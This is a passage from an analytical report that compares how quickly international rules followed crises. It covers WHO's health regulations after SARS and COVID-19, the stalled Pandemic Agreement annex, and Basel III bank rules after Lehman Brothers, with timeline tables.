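SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, and WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. The disease infected more than 8,000 people, mostly in China and elsewhere in Asia. The old regulations did not cover SARS, and China was not open about the early cases. WHO used its network to track the outbreak and issued recommendations to governments without any basis in the regulations.

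WHO's World Health Assembly made the first change on 28 May 2003, eleven weeks after the alert, in a resolution titled *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). It asked the director-general to take unofficial reports into account and, after informing the government concerned, to warn other countries of a serious threat. It also urged every member to name officials whom WHO could reach at any hour. WHO's secretariat had suggested these additions twelve days earlier in a draft with the same title. Members added a condition that WHO develop the criteria for its warnings with them. The resolution could take effect immediately because it mainly instructed WHO's staff, but it did not legally oblige any government to report an outbreak.

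Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" for the wider revision. The timetable only partly supports this. In December 2002, WHO already expected to submit the new regulations to the Assembly in 2005, and its Executive Board approved that plan on 24 January 2003, seven weeks before the SARS alert. The May resolution kept the same date, so SARS did not make adoption earlier than planned. But WHO had already abandoned five target dates, and the political negotiations had not yet begun, so without SARS, WHO would probably have missed the sixth too.

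WHO released a complete draft in January 2004. It held consultations in each region, received written comments from 39 members and issued a new version in September. More than 500 delegates from over 150 countries came to the first negotiating session that November. Neither that session nor a second one in February 2005 produced an agreed text. Negotiators met again in mid-May, and the Assembly adopted the regulations on 23 May 2005.

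Under the opt-out rule, the regulations entered into force on 15 June 2007, two years after the director-general notified members of their adoption. They applied to all 193 member states, according to CMAJ (2007), the journal of the Canadian Medical Association. WHO first declared an emergency under the regulations in 2009, during an influenza pandemic.

### Ten years and two years

| Step | Date | From the 1995 decision to revise | From the SARS alert |
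|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly backs WHO's use of unofficial reports in response to SARS | 28 May 2003 | 8 years | 2½ months |
| Adoption of the new regulations | 23 May 2005 | 10 years | 2 years 2 months |
| Entry into force | 15 June 2007 | 12 years 1 month | 4 years 3 months |
| First declared emergency | 2009 | About 14 years | About 6 years |
| Most states report that they have the required capacities | Not by November 2014 | More than 19 years | More than 11 years |

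The revision took many years if counted from the Assembly's decision in 1995, but two if counted from SARS to adoption.

In the two years after SARS, governments could draw largely on earlier work. Experts had recommended using unofficial sources in 1995, WHO had proposed by early 2001 that all serious events be reported, and workshops had begun to define the national capacities later that year.

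The ten-year figure includes this preparation, but also the failed experiment with syndromes and several years of little political attention to the revision, so a more urgent effort might have taken less time. The figure also leaves out the decades when WHO knew that governments were ignoring the old rules, because it starts with a decision to act and not with a disaster.

### The new duties

A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international public health emergency. Because the 24 hours start at the assessment, an outbreak can go unreported for longer if local doctors miss it or officials are slow to recognise it.

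Governments always have to report a few diseases, such as smallpox, polio and SARS. For other events they use a test with four questions, which Fidler describes from the January 2004 draft:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. A cluster of deaths from an unknown lung disease would qualify on the first two questions alone, even if nobody yet knew whether the disease could spread.

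The regulations also allow WHO to use unofficial sources, and they require governments to answer when WHO asks them to verify a report. If a government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. A government therefore has less to gain by staying silent, though WHO still has to decide whether to confront one of its own members.

The third main duty is to build the minimum capacities to detect, assess, report and respond to dangerous events, including at airports, ports and land crossings. In *International Health Regulations*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, the lawyer Gerald Schatz writes that only a few countries had the scientific capacity to comply fully. He calls the duty an "unfunded mandate" because the regulations expect richer countries to help poorer ones but do not say how much each should contribute.

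WHO officials said the new rules largely reflected informal procedures already in use, according to Agence France-Presse, cited in CIDRAP News' *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005). WHO had indeed used unofficial sources for years, with its members' knowledge, before they wrote the practice into law. But many governments would have to pay for laboratories, trained staff and surveillance systems they did not yet have.

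### The missed deadline and Ebola

Governments had until June 2012, five years after the revised regulations took effect, to establish the required capacities. Only 42 of 193 states, about 22 per cent, declared that they had done so, according to the expert review committee's report in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015). Another 118 states asked for and received two more years.

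By November 2014, 64 states said they met the standard, 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do. The committee recommended giving every state that asked until 2016. Governments had blamed the delays on wars, natural disasters, and shortages of money and staff. The committee added that some people wrongly saw the regulations as a matter for health ministries alone, and that the process had focused more on extending deadlines than on building capacities.

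These numbers come from governments' self-assessments, which the committee found to vary in quality. Some of the 64 states may have rated themselves too generously, and some of the 48 states that did not report may have met the standard.

The committee met during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which WHO had declared an international emergency earlier in 2014. It said the epidemic had shown how fragile some countries' health systems were and how much depended on detecting and containing an outbreak locally. Some governments imposed blanket travel bans that went beyond WHO's recommendations, much as others had overreacted to the plague in India twenty years before. The 2005 regulations let governments exceed the recommendations under certain conditions, and the committee wanted WHO to ask governments that did so for their public health reasons.

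Ebola led to no new binding rules. The World Health Assembly resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (WHO, 2024) lists only two earlier sets of amendments to the 2005 regulations, from 2014 and 2022. The 2014 amendment concerned yellow fever certificates, and members adopted it before WHO declared the Ebola emergency. The 2022 amendments came after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

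One likely reason is that the text already covered Ebola. Governments had to report such outbreaks and be able to respond to them, and poor countries needed money and trained people more than another obligation. But members could have used the crisis to settle who would pay for the capacity to respond, or to make outside inspections compulsory, and they did neither. In 2023 WHO was still giving governments a form for assessing their own capacities each year.

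## Pandemic rules after COVID-19

On 30 January 2020, WHO declared the new coronavirus spreading from China an international emergency under its 2005 regulations. In response to the pandemic, its members amended the regulations under the opt-out rule, and the amendments entered into force in September 2025. They also negotiated a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments cannot sign until they finish an annex on sharing viruses and the vaccines developed from them.

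The lags in the table run from the emergency declaration.

| Step | Amended health regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Adoption | 1 June 2024 (4 years 4 months) | 20 May 2025 (5 years 3½ months), without the annex |
| Entry into force | 19 September 2025 (5 years 7½ months) | Not by early December 2026 (more than 6 years 10 months) |
| First use | 17 May 2026 (6 years 3½ months) | None |
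| Wide coverage | From entry into force, on paper | None |

### A shorter wait for amendments

WHO's members first sped up the procedure for amending the 2005 regulations. An amendment used to take effect two years after the director-general notified governments of it. In May 2022 members cut that wait to one year, and the time for rejecting an amendment from eighteen months to ten. The two-year wait still applied to this change, so it took effect only on 31 May 2024.

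The next day, the last of its annual meeting, the World Health Assembly adopted the main package of amendments by consensus. The talks had nearly collapsed over money, fair access to medical products and compliance, and governments agreed on far fewer changes than they had originally proposed. WHO then took until 19 September 2024 to align the text in six languages and notify its members. Governments had from then until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations, according to a written answer from the UK Parliament, and the package entered into force two months later.

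The 2022 change brought the new rules into force a year sooner, so they already applied when Ebola broke out in central Africa in the spring of 2026. Under the old rule, they would not have taken effect until that September.

The most important rejection came from the United States, which sent it on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. President Donald Trump had decided in January to withdraw the country from WHO. The rejection did not delay the amendments for other countries.

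### What a "pandemic emergency" is

The old regulations had only one level of alarm, the international emergency. When WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect under those regulations. The amendments created a higher level called a "pandemic emergency".

An international health emergency becomes a pandemic emergency if it is caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid international action that involves whole governments, not only health ministries. A high risk of the first three is enough, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

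Tedros first applied the new test on 17 May 2026. He declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but decided that it was not a pandemic emergency. WHO (2026) rated the risk high in the region and low worldwide. By 20 May there were 53 confirmed and almost 600 suspected cases, and there was no approved vaccine for this species of the virus. For the first time, a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee that advises on such decisions. The committee met two days later and agreed with him on both points.

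The amended rules helped WHO classify the outbreak, but they did not make governments follow its advice. The United States barred travellers from three African countries, and Canada suspended immigration documents for their residents for ninety days. The legal researcher Reza Khabook argues in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that such blanket bans are hard to reconcile with the regulations, which allow measures beyond WHO's advice only if they are no more restrictive than necessary. Some governments had imposed similar restrictions during the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

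The new category would matter much more if the treaty were in force, because the treaty's most expensive obligation applies only in a pandemic emergency.

### A treaty that nobody can sign

In December 2021, twenty-two months after the emergency declaration, a special session of the Assembly set up a body to negotiate an agreement on pandemics. Members aimed for a treaty. They could have used the opt-out procedure for some of the agreement's contents, but WHO's constitution limits it to certain subjects, such as quarantine rules and standards for medicines.

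Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024), the talks stalled because rich and poor countries disagreed over issues including patents, technology transfer and access to pathogens. The World Health Assembly gave them another year. On 19 May 2025 a committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The full Assembly adopted it the next day.

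Governments met the extended deadline partly by postponing the hardest subject. The text published by WHO (2025) establishes a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, but leaves its rules to an annex. Under Article 31, the treaty opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts that annex. The date of adoption therefore makes governments look quicker than they were. States could start joining MARPOL and the nuclear conventions once they had adopted the text.

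The clause prevents governments from committing to cooperate in a pandemic before they know what they will get in return. But it also means that a dispute about one article is delaying all the others, including those on research, local production of medicines and supply chains. MARPOL created a similar problem in 1973 by requiring states to accept its chemical rules together with its oil rules.

Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and were due to finish by May 2026. On 1 May negotiators agreed they needed more time, and later that month the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).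 Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March 2027.

If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, more than seven years and three months will have passed since the emergency declaration. Sixty states or regional organisations must then ratify the treaty, which will enter into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification. The Convention on Nuclear Safety needed only 22 ratifications and took two years and four months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would bind its first members in September 2029, nearly ten years after the emergency declaration. Governments may ratify faster or slower than that, and another pandemic would probably speed them up.

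### What each side wants from the annex

A laboratory needs a sample of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, to design a vaccine against it. Fletcher (2023) recounts in *Pathogen Sharing* that during COVID-19 a Chinese scientist posted the sequence online, and the first vaccines went into production 66 days later. Countries with vaccine industries want to preserve that speed.

Most poorer countries remember that rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccine doses while others waited. Late and unequal access may have caused more than a million deaths, according to *Pandemic Talks*, an opinion article in Health Policy Watch. About a hundred low- and middle-income countries now want guaranteed access to vaccines, tests and medicines in return for sharing pathogens quickly, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026).

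The 2025 text already outlines a bargain. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of what it makes, as it makes it. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would set aside 10 million for WHO, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute the doses according to need.

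The treaty text does not define a participating manufacturer, which causes much of the dispute. Because a treaty binds states and not drug companies, the plan is for each company to sign a contract with WHO. A company has little reason to promise a fifth of its output unless it gets something it could not get otherwise.

Countries that supply pathogen samples want manufacturers to agree to share the benefits before they get access to the pathogen. Under the African countries' "federated model", samples and data would stay with the country that found them or with a regional centre. *Pandemic Talks*, by the journalist Kerry Cullinan (2026), explains that a user would register once with a central catalogue, which would pass each request to the centre holding the data. Before getting access, a manufacturer would have to accept that centre's terms and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10 per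 cent of any resulting product and sell another 10 per cent at cost. It could then analyse the data where they are stored and take away only the results.

The European Union and its allies object that such a system could slow research. In response, the African proposal cites a European genetics project that already works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. This reasonably addresses the concern about computing time, but a company's lawyers might take longer to approve a contract covering a fifth of its production.

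The EU prefers a "hybrid model". Physical samples would go through a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, while countries could choose how openly to share sequences. According to *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), a presentation of the proposal, contracts and other binding obligations would still apply. Users' obligations would depend on who they were and how serious the emergency was.

Pakistan told the Assembly in May that this arrangement would protect a handful of manufacturers and leave developing countries with goodwill gestures. Namibia objected that if countries "shall" share pathogens while benefits are only "options", the treaty would write inequity into international law. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report both speeches in *WHA79*, written for Third World Network. Because the group campaigns on behalf of developing countries and blames rich ones for the delay, its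 reports are more useful for details of the talks than for deciding who is at fault.

The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the demand for standard contracts as a "transactional approach". Speaking for a group of developing countries, Indonesia replied in September that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

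### Whether contracts would bind the companies

Under both models, conditions on access are strongest in the first days of an outbreak, when only one or two countries have the virus. They soon weaken as the virus reaches more countries, each of which can supply it. If nine of ten countries with the virus insist on a contract but the tenth posts the sequence on an open database, manufacturers can use that sequence without signing anything. The hybrid model makes this problem worse by accepting open sharing inside the system, but even the federated model could not stop countries outside the treaty from publishing what they found.

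Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes that governments refuse to let a company register or sell pandemic products unless it has a binding agreement with WHO to share them. Scientists could then exchange data freely, and nobody would have to prove which sequence a company had used to design its vaccine, a task Love thinks may be technically impractical.

This seems the better way to bind companies, because a manufacturer can find another copy of a virus more easily than another large market. But it would work only if governments with large markets enforced it, and some of them have resisted the contracts that supplier countries want. Those governments would also have to be willing to keep a vaccine off their own market in a pandemic if its maker had not signed. Supplier countries would give up the one thing they control and have to trust regulators elsewhere.

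Negotiators also disagree about which outbreaks the system should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause a serious outbreak short of a pandemic, but did not want to promise products for those outbreaks. One delegate from a developing country said that without benefits at this stage, governments could not accept a duty to share. Many developed countries also want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, saying that their scientists may find a virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody yet.

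### Why it has taken so long

Conflict over who gets access to pathogens and products explains most of the delay. Negotiations on the amendments and the treaty began with the same deadline, followed the same shock and involved nearly the same governments. Governments finished the amendments almost on time after dropping many of the contested proposals, but the treaty stalled over access, and the same dispute made negotiators miss the May 2026 deadline. The legal form mattered more after adoption, when the amendments took fifteen and a half months to become binding and the treaty had no fixed date for doing so.

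Trump announced the American withdrawal eight months after the first missed deadline, so it cannot explain that delay, but it may have made the later talks harder. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the treaty negotiations, has named it, along with wars, as a recurring obstacle. Yet the other governments reached agreement without the United States, which took no part in the final negotiations. Matthew Kavanagh, a health policy specialist at Georgetown University, suggested in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that the American absence might even be the best case, given the administration's hostility to global health work.

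The withdrawal has done more to limit what the new rules can achieve. The United States has a very large drug industry and is unlikely to join the treaty soon, so WHO would have to reach American companies through contracts or their sales elsewhere. The United States had also been WHO's largest contributor. Khabook writes that the lost money forced WHO to cut programmes, including some in the two countries where Ebola broke out.

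Little evidence links the delay to the dispute over whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory or from animals. The main disagreements Ramakrishnan describes are about definitions, notification and benefits. Suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 may have affected the talks indirectly, by making some governments more eager for strict reporting duties and others more protective of their sovereignty. The EU wants to prevent a country from hiding a dangerous pathogen it has identified, but governments had the same worry because of SARS in 2003 and still adopted new regulations two years later.

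Fading attention is a more plausible cause, but the loss of experienced people seems to be the bigger problem. The Australian diplomat Madeleine Heywood stepped down as vice-chair of the talks in July 2026 after five years. By then few of the original negotiators remained, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*. The British co-chair and another vice-chair left at about the same time. Amprou warned of this in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), and returned in November to help lead the talks. Governments had not lost all interest, since they held nine formal rounds in sixteen months. In the autumn of 2026 the UN General Assembly also called on them to finish.

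Some negotiators do not see the delay as a failure. Several delegations told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Da Silva Nunes said in May that a document of such technical and legal complexity required precision. Supplier countries also have reason to be patient, because they will have much less to bargain with once they have accepted a duty to share pathogens. Vague promises in return could leave them worse off than having no annex.

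Tedros, by contrast, told the negotiators in November that they needed only a system that worked and that they could strengthen with experience, not a perfect one for all time (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Amprou has also argued for accepting a less ambitious agreement and building on it. People who propose a modest AI body first and a stronger one later use the same reasoning.

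The treaty's amendment clause makes this advice riskier than it sounds. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three quarters of those voting must approve a change, and two thirds of all parties must then accept it before it binds any party that has accepted it. Technical annexes have a quicker opt-out procedure, with a six-month wait. Governments might use it to update a list of pathogens, but they would be unlikely to use it to raise the share of vaccines that companies must set aside. Supplier countries therefore have good reason to work now to get the main terms right.

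Countries that would rely on WHO for vaccines have less reason than others to wait until every detail of the pandemic agreement is settled, because delay mostly harms them. If a pandemic begins before the agreement is in force, it will not require any manufacturer to supply WHO with vaccines. The World Health Assembly's 2025 resolution only urges governments to follow the agreement voluntarily in that case.

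## Bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, governments rewrote the international rules for banks without negotiating a treaty. They strengthened an international board within seven months and had new standards for banks' capital, known as Basel III, within two years and three months. But these standards were not legally binding, so each country had to put them into its own rules. In early December 2026, more than eighteen years after Lehman's failure, the United States had still not adopted the last part of Basel III.

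### A stronger board in seven months

The finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, had met since 1999. Its leaders first met in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008, two months after Lehman's failure, and agreed on an action plan with many tasks due by the end of March. They also wanted the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of financial authorities mostly from rich countries, to admit emerging economies. At their second meeting, in London on 2 April 2009, they turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The board started work at once, although the leaders did not endorse its charter until 25 September, according to FSB (2009).

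The new board had more members and a wider mandate. It was to look for weaknesses in the financial system, review the work of the bodies that write financial standards, and help countries plan for the failure of large international firms. Members promised to implement international standards and undergo regular peer reviews, according to BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009). The first review, on bankers' pay, appeared in March 2010, eighteen months after Lehman's failure.

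These promises were political, and the charter created no legal obligations. The FSB cannot inspect a bank, fine a government or overrule a national regulator. It can publish the findings of its reviews and report to the G20 leaders, who may then put pressure on each other. In 2011, according to the FSB, the leaders called for the board to have a more lasting organisational basis. In January 2013 it became an association under Swiss law, which gave it a legal identity but no power over its members.

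The leaders could act quickly because the Forum already had a secretariat and ten years of experience, much as ICAO already had safety audits to copy in 2001. The leaders also asked governments to give up very little.

### What Basel III requires

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has written standards for banks since the 1970s. In September 2009, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh gave it until the end of 2010 to agree on stricter capital rules. The committee published them on 16 December 2010.

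Capital here means mainly the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left in it as profit. If borrowers fail to repay their loans, shareholders bear the loss before depositors do. The rules compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A simplified bank might have these assets, in millions of euros:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
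|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Business loans | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

The bank has borrowed 970 million from depositors and others, and its shareholders have supplied the remaining 30 million. Its capital ratio is therefore:

30 ÷ 600 = 5 per cent

The previous standard effectively required 2 per cent in common equity (shareholders' money), or 12 million for this bank. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5 per cent, or 27 million, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total of 42 million. A bank that meets the minimum but not the full buffer can stay open, but its regulator limits dividends and bonuses. To meet the full buffer, this bank would need another 12 million in common equity or would have to reduce its risk-weighted assets to about 429 million.

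Basel III also narrowed what banks could count as capital, limited borrowing relative to total assets, and required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The new minimum was to apply in stages from January 2013 to January 2015, and the buffer from January 2016 to January 2019. The long timetable made agreement easier and gave banks time to build capital from profits instead of cutting lending during a weak recovery.

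### The final package and its delays

The 2010 standards left one large problem unsolved. Regulators let many big banks estimate risk weights with their own models, and some models gave much lower figures than others for similar assets. If the bank in the example calculated its risk-weighted assets as 360 million instead of 600 million, its ratio would rise to 8.3 per cent, above the required 7, although it had no more capital.

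On 7 December 2017 the Basel Committee published a final package that limits this effect. Its "output floor" prevents a bank's modelled total from falling below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard method. For the example bank, the floor is 435 million and the ratio falls to 6.9 per cent, just short of what the bank needs. The package also revised the standard risk weights and the rules for losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. New rules for banks' trading followed in January 2019.

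The package was due to take effect in January 2022, with the floor reaching its full level five years later. In March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading, the Committee's oversight body postponed everything by a year. Many members missed the new date. By the end of September 2025, the main standards were in effect in around 80 per cent of member jurisdictions, but in more than half of those they had taken effect only in the previous twelve months, according to the Basel Committee. The trading rules were in effect in nearly 40 per cent of jurisdictions. Only about a third of members had fully implemented every revised standard, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

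The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025. It postponed the trading rules twice, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027, to keep pace with other major jurisdictions and protect "the global level playing field", according to JD Supra. The United Kingdom's regulator first proposed January 2025 for most of the package and has since moved the date to January 2027. It justified the last postponement by citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans.

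The United States is furthest behind among the three. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that would have raised affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither became law. In March 2026 the regulators issued new proposals that would cut the largest banks' requirements by 2.4 per cent, or by 4.8 per cent when combined with changes to stress tests, according to staff in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). A bank that must now hold $100 billion in capital would need about $116 billion under the 2023 proposal and less than $98 billion under the 2026 proposals, although the estimates do not cover exactly the same banks.

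The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has scheduled a vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). Even if the Fed approves the rules, they may not apply soon, because the March proposal set no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

### Did avoiding a treaty save time?

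| Step | Date | Time since Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders create the FSB | 2 April 2009 | 6½ months |
| Basel Committee adopts Basel III | 16 December 2010 | 2 years 3 months |
| First countries apply it | January 2013 | 4 years 3½ months |
| EU and United States begin applying it | January 2014 | 5 years 3½ months |
| Basel Committee adopts the final package | 7 December 2017 | Almost 9 years 3 months |
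| EU applies most of the final package | January 2025 | 16 years 3½ months |
| United States applies the final package | Not by early December 2026 | More than 18 years |

Credit markets had seized up in August 2007, thirteen months before Lehman failed, and the Forum had already published recommendations in April 2008. Counting from August 2007, the FSB was established after about twenty months, and the first Basel III standards were issued after three years and four months.

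Comparing Basel III with a reform of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives some idea of how much time soft law saved. On 15 December 2010, the day before the Basel Committee published its standards, the IMF's governors approved a change to the fund's founding treaty and a doubling of members' financial contributions. The change needed the consent of members with 85 per cent of the votes, which gave the United States a veto. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016, more than five years after adoption, whereas the EU and the United States began applying Basel III after three years. However, the IMF reform also shifted votes towards emerging economies, which made it controversial for reasons unrelated to banks.

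The same committee adopted both Basel packages as soft law, but the second has taken longer to apply. The EU started applying the first after three years and most of the second after seven. The United States took three years for the first and has already spent nine on the second. The pandemic accounts for one year of the official delay. Most of the remaining difference must come from politics and the content of the rules, because the legal route was the same.

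### Why agreement was quick and application slow

The Basel Committee could agree quickly on the first standards because its members were specialists who already knew each other and were revising an existing text. The crisis had shown what was wrong with that text, and the leaders had set a deadline. No parliament had to approve the result, which made agreement easier but postponed arguments that treaty negotiators would have had to settle with their governments first.

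The arguments over Basel III came up again in each jurisdiction. In the EU, the European Commission proposed a law in October 2021, but member governments and the European Parliament had to agree on it, and it was not published until June 2024. In the United States, three agencies have to agree on the rules and consult the public. Their 2023 proposal failed because of widespread opposition in Congress, the banking industry and the Federal Reserve's own board, according to *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm also notes that the proposal differed significantly from the Basel text and would have raised capital standards significantly, so its opponents did not necessarily oppose Basel III itself.

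Banks had good reason to fight over the details, because capital that supports one loan cannot support another and higher requirements can reduce shareholders' returns. Bank lobby groups ran television advertisements against the 2023 proposal. They could also tell each government that stricter or earlier rules would help foreign competitors. The EU and British postponements show that this argument was effective once the United States had fallen behind. Basel III had no mechanism like MARPOL's tonnage threshold to bind competitors at the same time, so each country that was ready had a reason to wait for the others.

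Urgency had also faded. At the March 2026 meeting, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that parts of the rules might need recalibrating. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that excessive requirements had restricted credit and pushed lending towards less regulated firms. These officials gave much more weight to the drawbacks of strict rules than regulators had in 2010, when the main worry was banks failing.

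### What the peer reviews found

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has sent teams to compare each member's rules with the international text. They grade the rules on a four-point scale from compliant to non-compliant. By 2016 they had reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital. Some countries, including China and Brazil, changed their rules during the review to remove differences.

Large jurisdictions could keep their rules despite a bad grade. In December 2014 the reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, and those of the United States "largely compliant". One of their main objections to the EU's rules was an exemption that let banks hold no capital against certain risks on derivatives contracts with companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept this exemption in its 2024 law. In the most recent published reviews, from December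 2025, the United Kingdom received "largely compliant" grades on the standards for stable funding and for large exposures to single borrowers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

The reviewers have more information than those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety because they can read the actual rules, and they can also publish a grade. But a country with compliant rules may still supervise its banks badly. The Basel Committee also compares how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets, but it cannot do this for the final package until members have fully implemented the package. The Committee began reviewing national rules on the package in 2025 and expects to publish the last reports in the second quarter of 2030, more than 21 years after Lehman's failure.

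### Early capital and late concessions

Supporters of the soft-law approach can point out that banks complied early. In June 2011 the large international banks that the Committee monitored had common equity averaging about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and many were below the new standard. By June 2015 the average was about 11½ per cent, and all the banks met the full 7 per cent requirement, three and a half years before the deadline. Investors could compare banks with the final requirement as soon as the Committee published it, so a bank that planned to wait until 2019 risked looking weak.

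Basel III was one of several reasons banks changed their behaviour. In May 2009, eight months after Lehman's failure and well before the new standards existed, American regulators tested nineteen large banks against a severe recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion. Investors were also more cautious after the crisis. Still, the published standard had an effect years before it was fully binding.

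Critics of the later stages also have good evidence. The Committee estimated that its 2016 trading rules would raise capital requirements for trading risks by about 40 per cent, and the 2019 version reduced that increase to about 22 per cent. The EU gave banks temporary relief from parts of the output floor. In the United States, a reform meant to complete the response to the crisis has become part of a package that lowers requirements. Federal Reserve staff told the governors that the lower requirements could make bank failures and crises more likely, though only by an "immaterial amount".

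The American proposals are stricter in some respects. They would make banks with at least $100 billion in assets count most unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, phased in over five years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Large American banks already have to meet their requirements under a standard calculation as well as a model-based one, so the missing output floor matters less there. Federal Reserve staff expected overall requirements to remain at least as strict as before the COVID-19 pandemic, when banks already had much more capital than in 2008.

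On this evidence, the late concessions have reversed only a small part of the post-crisis increase in bank capital. But most of that increase came while governments and investors still clearly remembered the losses. The rules left until 2017 met better-organised opposition, and each government could weaken them when writing them into law because no treaty bound it to the original terms.

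## Why some responses took months and others decades

Each row of the table pairs a shock with the main new rule that followed it, ordered from the quickest adoption to the slowest. Every interval starts on the date of the shock, and "unfinished" means the interval had not ended at the last count.

| Shock | Main new rule | Adoption | Entry into force | First use | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
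| Chernobyl explosion, April 1986 | Nuclear notification convention | 5 months | 6 months | Unfinished: no formal use in the first 12 years | Within 3 years by number of reactors, but nobody checks |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Airport security audits | 9 months | No treaty needed | 14 months | About 4 years |
| SARS alert, March 2003 | Revised health regulations | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months | About 6 years | 4 years 3 months on paper; unfinished after 11 years for the required capacities |
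| Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Basel III | 2 years 3 months | Not binding; first national rules after 4 years 3½ months | About 4 years (first peer reviews) | 5 years 3½ months for the 2010 rules; unfinished after 18 years for the final package |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 3½ months, without its annex | Unfinished after 6 years 10 months | Unfinished | Unfinished |
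| Iraq's admission, July 1991 | Model Additional Protocol | 5 years 10 months | 6 years 5 months | After 6 years 5 months | Almost 13 years by size of nuclear industry |
| *Torrey Canyon* wreck, March 1967 | MARPOL | 6 years 7½ months | 16 years 6½ months | After 16 years 6½ months | 16 years 6½ months by tonnage |

The slowest adoption took sixteen times as long as the quickest, and the median was two years and three months. The time to reach wide coverage varied less, partly because progress on the quickly adopted rules slowed after adoption. The notification convention did not bind the United States until October 1988 or France until April 1989, according to the IAEA's list of parties. By then it also bound the Soviet Union and Japan, and these four countries had more than half of the world's power reactors. No rule in the table reached wide coverage within two years of its shock.

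### Bodies, drafts and costs

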